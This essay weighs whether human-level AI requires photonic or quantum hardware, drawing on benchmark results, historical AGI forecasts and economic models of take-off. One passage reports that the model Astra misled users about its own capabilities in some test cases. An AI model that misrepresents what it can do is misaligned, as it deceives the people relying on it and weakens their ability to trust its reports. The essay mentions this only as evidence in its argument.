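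Which harness is fairer depends on what is being compared. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For comparing models with people, the adapter seems at least as fair, since the human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more moves than people even after it could solve the games. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

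### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected second version, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI gives no human score, but probably few mathematicians could solve many of the problems outside their own fields, so by this measure Astra is well beyond an ordinary competent person.

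Unlike research problems, however, these problems already have known answers. Astra's work on prime numbers is closer to research. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs, so mathematicians can check them, but it is unclear from "helped" how much of the work on the 186 result people did.

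Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speed-ups. The source is a newsletter, which is weak evidence that the proof is correct. If it is correct, an AI system running on conventional chips has settled a question about what quantum computers can do.

### Longer tasks and AI research

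METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer tell how far past that point the best models are.

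A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will complete 69-step tasks about half the time, but only 22-step tasks if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% makes both numbers about ten times larger, which helps explain why horizons can grow so fast.

The ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion is AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude was leading. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help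 Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully.

Both companies have reasons to make their progress look impressive, but Anthropic also reports a limit. Anthropic (2026) states in its *Transparency Hub* that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher threshold for autonomy. A model would reach it if it could replace large groups of leading scientists, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where rapid progress could be dangerous. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks in biology-related tests.

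### What these systems still do badly

OpenAI's own results show that near-perfect scores in mathematics don't carry over to everything else. Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test; and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science test. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests either, so the results don't show how far Astra is from a competent worker.

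High scores can also be misleading. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older flaws during training, so it built a version using only flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0%. Part of the original score could have come from familiarity with the flaws, though the new tasks may be harder for other reasons.

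The most thorough case against these systems concerns how they learn. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, uses the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Even assuming that a professional practises for two-thirds of every day from birth to 35, or about 23 years in total, the post calculates that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar's winning rate levelled off because it could not learn its opponents' weaknesses as they learned its own.

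The post argues that intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, and that having many slowly acquired skills is no substitute. It also asks why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. The prime-number results largely answer that. Astra worked out new games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, which weakens the claim that AI can't adapt quickly.

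But Astra learned to do this through an enormous amount of training. What it discovers in one game doesn't change its parameters, so it has to keep the discovery in its notes or the conversation record. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asks whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously. Brockman considers the way a system stores its memories a detail, and says that writing things down has gone "unreasonably far". Notes may be enough for a task that takes a day, but it is less clear that they can replace the years of practice behind a surgeon's or a negotiator's judgement.

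Physical skills lag further behind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but if this means the robot mishandles one part in 25, a factory would not accept the same rate from a person. Sorting parts is also a narrower job than repairing a car or cleaning a house.

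### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A single AI system that has an ability and runs on conventional chips is enough to show that the ability doesn't require photonic or quantum hardware. If every conventional system tested lacks the ability, the ability still may not require such hardware, because the failures could be due to the algorithm, the training data, the amount of training or the harness.

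A model's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark can result from its settings rather than the limits of silicon chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it ran in a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

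Repeated attempts also help to separate the explanations. On SRE-Bench, which requires working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. The same model on the same kind of hardware could therefore solve most of the tasks it failed the first time, so the problem on those tasks was reliability.

Scores on AutomationBench have risen quickly too, from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for Astra in September and, according to TecAdmin, 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. Different companies ran these tests, so the exact gains are uncertain. Some of the improvement probably came from using more chips, which would support the view that AI needs a lot of hardware, but not that it needs a different kind.

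A success on conventional chips shows only that the tested ability does not require new hardware. Someone who believes human-level AI needs new hardware can always point to abilities that AI still lacks, such as skilled physical work. They could also argue that silicon can support each ability separately but not all of them together. That argument is harder to maintain now that one model plays unfamiliar games, does research mathematics and operates ordinary office software.

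### Human level by either standard

Under Dettmers's looser standard, a human-level system may make silly mistakes if it solves problems better than people on average. Astra meets this standard in mathematics and in the ARC-AGI-3 games. It is unknown whether it does so across all cognitive work, because nobody has tested AI and ordinary workers on a representative sample of paid work. Brockman told reporters that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Axios, and Huang said the same of Astra. Both have a commercial interest in the claim, since Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips. Still, their view is no longer absurd under the looser standard, which is the one under which Dettmers drops his objection to silicon.

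His strict standard allows no silly mistakes and requires a reasonable response to any problem. Current systems fail it. For example, in an OpenAI test, Astra misled users about what it could do in 4.2% of cases, whereas a competent employee rarely claims abilities they don't have. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of training, far more than a human would, and Astra's efficiency in one kind of game doesn't show that it can learn every skill as efficiently.

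But failing a strict standard doesn't mean the chips are the cause. The rate of misleading claims was 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it fell by about two-thirds from one model to the next without any new kind of hardware. Even the forum post on scaling attributes AI's limits mostly to missing data and unsolved research problems. For instance, it argues that AI's difficulty in learning from video isn't due to a lack of computing power.

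The post's only argument about physical resources relies on a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. He found that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If silicon became 207 times more efficient, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the improvement still possible, the electricity needed would fall to about 2.4% of the world's supply. But the post adds that scaling up by the same factor once more would take a trillion data centres, a million times as many. No proposed hardware offers a millionfold saving for each expansion, so the obstacle would be the training method.

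### What would point to hardware

Researchers could attribute a missing ability to the hardware only if they held everything else fixed. The clearest case would be an algorithm that has the ability but runs too slowly on conventional chips. Suppose a program controlling a robot could catch a ball in a simulation running at a tenth of normal speed, but dropped it at full speed. Its algorithm and training would be good enough, but it would react too slowly. If engineers had tried smaller models, faster chips and shorter connections without success, and the same program caught the ball when it ran on a photonic processor, that would be strong evidence that the task needed photonic hardware.

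For slower kinds of thinking, evidence of a hardware limit would have to come from scaling. Researchers would train a series of models with the same method and measure how much computation each further improvement took. If the ability kept improving steadily, but reaching human level would take more computation than any affordable silicon cluster could supply, hardware would be a real obstacle. The case would be much stronger if different algorithms and better data left the requirement about the same. Scores that jump when someone changes a harness suggest that better software could still improve results a lot.

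Shainline's company could make a more direct comparison by training one of the brain-like networks it has designed both in simulation on GPUs and on its own superconducting chips, with the same data and a fixed limit on time or energy. If only the superconducting version learned the task within the limit, the difference would come from the hardware. But a conventional model with a different design might learn the same task with less time or energy, so the comparison would also have to include the best conventional system available.

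## Forecasts and surveys that give hardware a role

Forecasters have often turned estimates of the brain's computation into dates. If the best computer performs C operations a second, human-level AI needs R, and speed doubles every D years, computers will be fast enough after

t = D × log<sub>2</sub>(R / C) years

Because the date depends on the logarithm of R, even a large error in R changes it only a little. A requirement a thousand times higher adds about ten doublings. But the formula estimates when the hardware will be available, not when AI will be achieved, and it works only while the doubling continues.

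### Dates for brain-equivalent computers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used this method with two values of R. The higher, 10<sup>17</sup>, comes from counting the signals at every synapse. The lower, 10<sup>14</sup>, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* also checks his figure against chess. He rated the chess computer Deep Blue at a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and it played about as well as Garry Kasparov. The result is consistent with his figure if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody knows the real share.

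The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, about six doublings short of the lower figure and sixteen short of the higher. Bostrom tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and expected leading AI laboratories to have equally fast machines within another ten years. In a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he used a two-year doubling time and expected the best supercomputer to reach the higher figure before 2019.

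In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. He gave one date for supercomputers to reach that speed and another for a machine costing $1,000.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004 to 2008 | passed by 2005 |
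| Bostrom, higher figure | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015 to 2024 | passed in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2010 | passed in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, for $1,000 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | about 2023 | missed |

Kurzweil's supercomputer dates were good, but his date for $1,000 of computing was not, even by his own later numbers. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that a dollar buys 135 billion calculations a second. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he said half a trillion. Both times he describes a 75-quadrillion-fold rise from 0.000007 in 1939, which fits only the larger number. At half a trillion per dollar, $1,000 buys 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, a fortieth of what he predicted. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI chips, $1,000 would buy the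 predicted amount around 2033. His forecast had assumed that special circuits would make brain-like calculations at least 100 times cheaper.

Fast hardware did not bring human-level AI. Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for programmers to imitate its methods. He doubted backpropagation, which corrects a network's parameters by working backwards through it, because he thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest language models. He was roughly right about the speed of computers but wrong about how the software would be developed. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

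Neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil thought new physics was an obstacle. Bostrom assumed that quantum effects don't matter to high-level thinking. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, and listed optical and quantum computing among the technologies that could take over. He expected new hardware to keep computing power growing without a delay.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would match human abilities by 2029. He later put the singularity at 2045, and in the 2024 interview he kept both dates. He also said there that he had estimated that matching people would take about a trillion calculations a second, one twenty-thousandth of his 2001 number. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since that is what his graph shows. If he didn't, he greatly lowered the requirement without changing the 2029 date, which would suggest that he doesn't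 base the date on the hardware calculation.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045. He forecast that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second. When he wrote, the world already spent more than $10<sup>11</sup> a year on computing. At that price and spending, one year's purchases would equal about 500 million brains. Kurzweil extends the trend until machine computation vastly exceeds human computation. AI Impacts points out that the amount of machine computation needed to transform society is a guess.

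### Dettmers's window of 2035 to 2037

Dettmers published his forecast in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, a 2020 discussion in which people posted probability distributions for human-level AI. His has a very odd shape. AGI arrives between 2035 and 2037, or it never does. He reasoned as follows:

1. Conventional hardware could realistically improve by two more orders of magnitude, and networks designed to spread across many chips might add one or two. Neither would be nearly enough.
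2. Quantum computers might grow in power double exponentially, a conjecture known as Neven's law.
3. If the burden of error correction grows exponentially, quantum computers will interest chemists but be useless for AI.
4. If it grows more slowly, they overtake conventional computers in 2035, and by 2037 they are vastly more powerful.

Even then, loading images and video might be too slow for AGI, though he expected such machines to be excellent at language.

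Error correction now looks better than he feared. In Quantinuum's October 2026 experiment on its Helios computer, the error rate fell about twelvefold on average each time the code's distance increased by 2, while the number of qubits grew only with the square of the distance. The weak step in his argument is Neven's law. If the number of qubits doubles at regular intervals, the number of amplitudes grows double exponentially, from 4 to 16 to 256 to 65,536, but nobody has an algorithm that turns those amplitudes into general progress in AI. Quantum computers could therefore meet his condition on errors by 2035 without being useful for training a model.

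His prediction for conventional chips can now be partly checked. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If OpenAI ran 100,000 Blackwell chips at 40% of peak speed for three months to train Astra, that would be about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 2,500 times as much. This is within the three to four orders of magnitude he allowed in total, so the growth in computing hasn't refuted him. However, he also wrote that chips would hit their physical limits within a couple of years and that models "will not improve much further", and models have since improved a great deal. He expected a switch to wafer-sized chips, but the leading developers still train on GPUs, TPUs and similar processors.

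Another participant disputed the idea that the speed of light limits a brain-like machine. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next, and light covers 1,500 kilometres in that time, which is nearly the radius of the moon. A machine as big as the moon could therefore pass signals between its artificial neurons as quickly as a brain does. This is a good argument about brain-like machines, but it doesn't apply to present training methods, which make chips exchange data far more often than every 5 milliseconds.

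### What he accepts under a looser definition

Under his looser standard for AGI, Dettmers said he would be "pretty much in line" with the AI researcher Ethan Perez. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques, between 2024 and 2037, most likely around 2029. He got this figure by multiplying the chances of three stages: 3/4 for human-level language, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding action.

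Perez spread the remaining 75% evenly over the years in which someone might make the necessary breakthroughs, with 15 percentage points of it after 2100. That implies about a 38% chance by the end of 2037, and a 50% chance only in the early 2050s. So under the looser definition, Dettmers can accept AGI on silicon in the 2020s as a real possibility, but not as the most likely outcome.

Perez gave a 5% chance that by 2100 researchers will have the right ideas but not enough computing power. This estimate is useful because most forecasters never separate a lack of ideas from a lack of computing power. It isn't independent of Dettmers, though, since Perez said he took his figures for the limits of scaling mostly from conversations with him.

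Daniel Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates for AGI were among the earliest in the thread, considered three cases based on how much more computation AGI would need. If it needed less than five orders of magnitude more, existing chips would suffice, which is called a hardware overhang. Five to seven would require an enormous project, and more than seven would have to wait for new ideas. A year later he moved his median to 2030, but lowered his probability of AGI arriving by 2025, because four or more orders of magnitude would require new chip factories. This hardware delay is much more ordinary than the one Dettmers describes, and money can shorten it.

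The thread's forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. One contributor ignored hardware almost entirely and arrived at 2084 by assuming an even chance that the search for AGI, begun in 1956, would last twice as long as it already had.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy asks when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Bostrom and Kurzweil had counted only the computation needed to run the finished system. Her method has four steps:

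1. Estimate the brain's computation, at around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.
2. Use biology to form several hypotheses about how much computation the training would take.
3. Reduce these amounts over time as algorithms improve, by half every two to three years or so.
4. Project how much computation the biggest spender could buy each year, and find the probability that it is enough.

The lifetime hypothesis multiplies 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds in thirty years. The evolution hypothesis adds up the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Another hypothesis uses the size of the human genome to estimate how many parameters training has to set.

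Cotra put the most weight on three hypotheses about neural networks. In all three, the model needs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP for each second of experience and 10<sup>15</sup> examples to learn from. Training takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if the model needs one second of experience per example to tell whether it did well, 10<sup>33</sup> if it needs 1,000 seconds, and 10<sup>36</sup> if it needs a million seconds (about twelve days).

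The table shows the power a one-year training run would draw at the H100's peak efficiency and at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's efficiency limit.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Training FLOP | Power with H100s | Power at silicon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10<sup>24</sup> | 22 kW | 110 W |
| Neural network, short tasks | 20% | 10<sup>30</sup> | 22 GW | 110 MW |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 30% | 10<sup>33</sup> | 22,000 GW | 110 GW |
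| Genome | 10% | 10<sup>33</sup> | 22,000 GW | 110 GW |
| Neural network, long tasks | 15% | 10<sup>36</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> W | 110,000 GW |
| Evolution | 10% | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> W | 10<sup>19</sup> W |

(Cotra reserved the other 10% for the chance that none of these would be enough.)

Conventional chips could handle training on short tasks, using about as much power as two dozen of today's largest data centres. The 10<sup>33</sup> hypotheses are borderline. Training at that scale would use about six times the world's electricity with H100s, but about a fifth of what the United States uses with chips near silicon's limit. Finishing the run in a year would also require faster connections than those that set Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit.

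The long-task and evolution hypotheses, which together carry a quarter of the weight, require more computation than silicon could provide with the algorithms of 2020. Training would take about 30 times the world's electricity under the first and about 60 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth under the second. New hardware could meet the evolution figure on this planet's energy only if it were vastly more efficient than silicon can ever be, and a developer facing either energy requirement would do better to look for another way of training. That quarter is therefore not the probability that AI needs photonic or quantum machines.

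The compute used in training runs so far falls between the hypotheses' estimates. The largest run of 2024 used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the plain lifetime figure, and didn't produce human-level AI. Astra does research mathematics, and its training used less than 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP even if it lasted a year, which is under a hundredth of the short-task figure. Mathematics is only part of transformative AI, so this doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, but it counts against the ones that would need more than silicon.

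In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly for two reasons unrelated to better chips. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative.

### Objections to the method

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that we can learn very little from the brain's use of computation about a machine that works differently, because the amount a machine needs depends on its algorithm, which nobody knows in advance. He writes part of the argument as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who defends his dates by pointing to a remarkably regular graph of computing power. Yudkowsky also notes that people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons but not their dates, and that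 some experts thought they were fifty years away when they were two years away.

The objection applies to forecasts of late dates as well as early ones. If estimates of the brain's computing power can't show that enough hardware will lead to AI by a particular year, they also can't show that silicon is too slow.

A participant in the 2020 thread objected more narrowly that Cotra's model leaves out how pre-transformative AI would speed up AI research, which would make her dates too late.

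By contrast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditions, including cheap enough computation and much larger production of chips and power. A critic in the comments applied its comparison between brains and computers to small animals. Boston Dynamics' robots seem to control their movements better than such animals do, using close to one FLOP for each synapse in the animal's brain. The critic argued that the paper's assumptions imply this should be impossible.

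### What surveys have asked

In 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They asked when AI would reach milestones such as passing the Turing test and doing Nobel-quality science, with and without a large increase in funding. Most respondents expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed sharply about the order of the milestones. They also doubted that massive funding would help much. This suggests they didn't see a shortage of existing chips as the main obstacle, since more money should have fixed that, but they may still have thought AI needed machines nobody had invented. The survey is weak evidence about expert opinion in general, because it covered only 21 people, all interested enough in AGI to attend the conference.

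Pew Research Center's *Could a quantum leap someday aid ethical AI?* comes from a 2021 report for which Pew canvassed a non-random sample of 602 people. Pew asked how likely quantum computing was to help create ethical AI within ten years, not whether human-level AI needs it, but a few respondents addressed necessity anyway. Andrea Romaoli Garcia, an international lawyer, wrote that quantum computers "are necessary to allow the ultimate implementations of AI". A technology developer disagreed and said that switching to quantum computing would be like compiling the same program for another processor, which should give equivalent results, perhaps faster or more cheaply.

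A predicted date for human-level AI doesn't show what hardware the respondent had in mind. Someone who answers 2050 may expect it to depend on quantum computers, better algorithms or more power stations. To find out whether experts are counting on photonic or quantum processors, a survey would have to ask each of them for a second date, assuming that those processors never mature. If both dates were the same, the expert would not be counting on those processors.

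## How a need for new hardware would change take-off

When AI reaches human level doesn't determine how fast it improves afterwards. It could reach that level in 2030 and take thirty years to get far beyond it, or reach it in 2070 and take a month. If AI needed photonic or quantum hardware, waiting for that hardware would delay a singularity. People who expect this often conclude that the singularity would also be slow, but that depends on how much suitable hardware exists when human-level AI arrives, how quickly more can be built, and how much AI can improve without additional hardware.

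### Hardware overhang

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that human-level software would follow within another twenty years. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarised their conclusion that the speed of take-off depends on whether hardware or software arrives last.

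If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. They have little computing power left for extra copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as the available hardware grows. If software is the last requirement, computers have kept improving while researchers looked for the right ideas. The spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, lets people run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version, almost immediately. Salamon (2011) likewise argued that if software is the bottleneck, AI might be far faster than humans from the start.

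An overhang can build up quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if software arrived five years after the hardware was sufficient, capacity would have grown nearly 400-fold in the meantime. The size of any overhang today depends on how much computing power human-level AI requires. The roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 could run 15 million copies if each needs one H100 equivalent, but only 15 if each needs Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

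Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would start gradually and a late one would be sharp, and he found it hard to argue coherently for a "late but smooth singularity". But he assumed that ordinary processors would reach human level by around 2040, so only missing software could cause a long delay. If AI needs a kind of machine that nobody can build yet, hardware causes the delay, and a late, smooth singularity becomes coherent.

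### Running an AI and training it

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so scarce hardware is less likely to mean a slow start. Suppose a developer can only just afford the 100,000 chips needed to train a human-level system, and each copy needs ten chips to run. As soon as training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies.

The effect on take-off depends on whether AI would need the new hardware to run or only to train. If a quantum computer were needed only to find a model's parameters, people could copy those parameters to existing data centres, whose conventional chips could then run many copies at once (a "hardware overhang"). If the model also needed the new hardware to run, those data centres could not run it, and take-off would have to wait for factories to build enough of the new machines.

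Going from one prototype to a million machines takes about 20 doublings, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. That would take 20 years at one doubling a year, or five years at one a quarter. AI computing capacity currently doubles about every seven months, and at that rate it would take nearly 12 years. A new industry might double faster at first, since building a second prototype is easier than building a second factory, and then slow down once it had to expand production.

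An intelligence explosion may take fewer than a million machines, though. If Shainline's cortex-sized machine ran 30,000 times as fast as a brain, as he hoped in 2020, and thought as well as a person, it could do as much thinking as 30,000 people. About 33 of them could match a million people. Going from one machine to 33 is about five doublings, which would take five years at one doubling a year or 15 months at one a quarter. So take-off would be slow only if the new machines were scarce and not much faster than people.

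### Software that matures during the wait

A long wait for hardware would also give researchers time to work on software. They could test small versions of their designs in simulation, improve training methods and collect data. When the new machine arrived, they could run mature software at full size, and AI might improve abruptly.

An extreme model in the appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper makes this easy to see. Let T be the computing power available for training, A the quality of the algorithms and C the AI's capability:

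C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is less than T. Suppose researchers have reached A = 1,000 but have only T = 10. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and further work on algorithms changes nothing. If a new machine then raises T to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000 × 1,000, or a million. A hundredfold increase in computing power produces a ten-thousandfold increase in capability. If A had been only 10, the same machine would have raised capability from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold increase.

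The pattern is real, though weaker than in the model. In one estimate, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for the largest training runs by a factor of 2.5 a year, but for small runs by a factor of only 1.5. Some good ideas may therefore have little effect until larger machines exist.

Against this, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers have no incentive to invent algorithms for machines they don't have, and no way to test them. This problem would be worse for a brain-like photonic machine than for a larger cluster of GPUs, because experience with GPUs might not carry over. Shainline says his networks need new theory about training. If researchers can't develop that theory until they have the machine, software will arrive last after all, and factories could build up a surplus of the new machines in the meantime.

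Even a large jump would not necessarily be an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number that compares how strongly AI's improvements feed into further improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound only if this number is above 1. Progress can be rapid without compounding, and compounding can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. For example, a new photonic machine could make AI much better in a month, and progress could then return to its old pace.

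### Returns to research

In growth models, whether AI progress accelerates depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θA<sup>φ</sup>F<sup>λ</sup>

Here F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

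Suppose AI takes over the research. Making the algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so F grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>φ+λ−1</sup>, which rises only if φ + λ exceeds 1. If φ is below 1, this is the same as requiring r = λ/(1 − φ) to exceed 1, where r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same threshold.

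The table shows ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, for three values of r, assuming λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both an explosion and a loop that quickly fades. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would accelerate. Mathematically, an r of 1.2 would produce infinitely many doublings in under five years, but in Forethought's model, further improvements become harder to find as software approaches its limits.

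### When a fixed stock of hardware stops the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* offers these software improvements as an answer to the concern that hardware would hold AI back. AI could become much more capable on existing chips, without waiting for new factories. However, researchers also need chips for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

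Whitfill and Wu combine research computing K and researchers L in a standard formula from economics:

F = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

The weight γ sets the importance of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace computing, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. The table gives research effort when K stays at 1 and γ is one half.

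| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | almost 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If computing stays fixed and σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. When σ is 0.5, for example, a million researchers achieve less than twice as much as one, because they don't have enough computing to test their ideas. Growth can then keep accelerating only if φ is greater than 1, meaning that discoveries make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, growth can keep accelerating as long as φ + λ exceeds 1, which is the same condition that would apply if computing didn't matter.

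They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, so a company that could easily substitute computing for researchers should have bought much more computing per employee. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion. But larger models need larger experiments, so they also measured research computing by the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models. That estimate was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

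Neither number is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The results would be the same for any constant share, but could change if the share varied over time. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit to the data is weak evidence that the equation is right.

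The shortage of experiments would be severe if the hardware existed only as a single prototype. The first human-level AI would need that machine both to think and to test improved versions of itself. Until someone built a second machine, each hour of experiments would leave the AI one less hour to think.

A shortage could also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the amount of computing power were fixed, people or AI might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past progress came while companies kept buying more chips, so forecasts based on it may underestimate what researchers could do without additional chips.

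### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could already accelerate with no growth in computing or human staff. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year.
2. The effect of better AI on research effort is unknown.
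3. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

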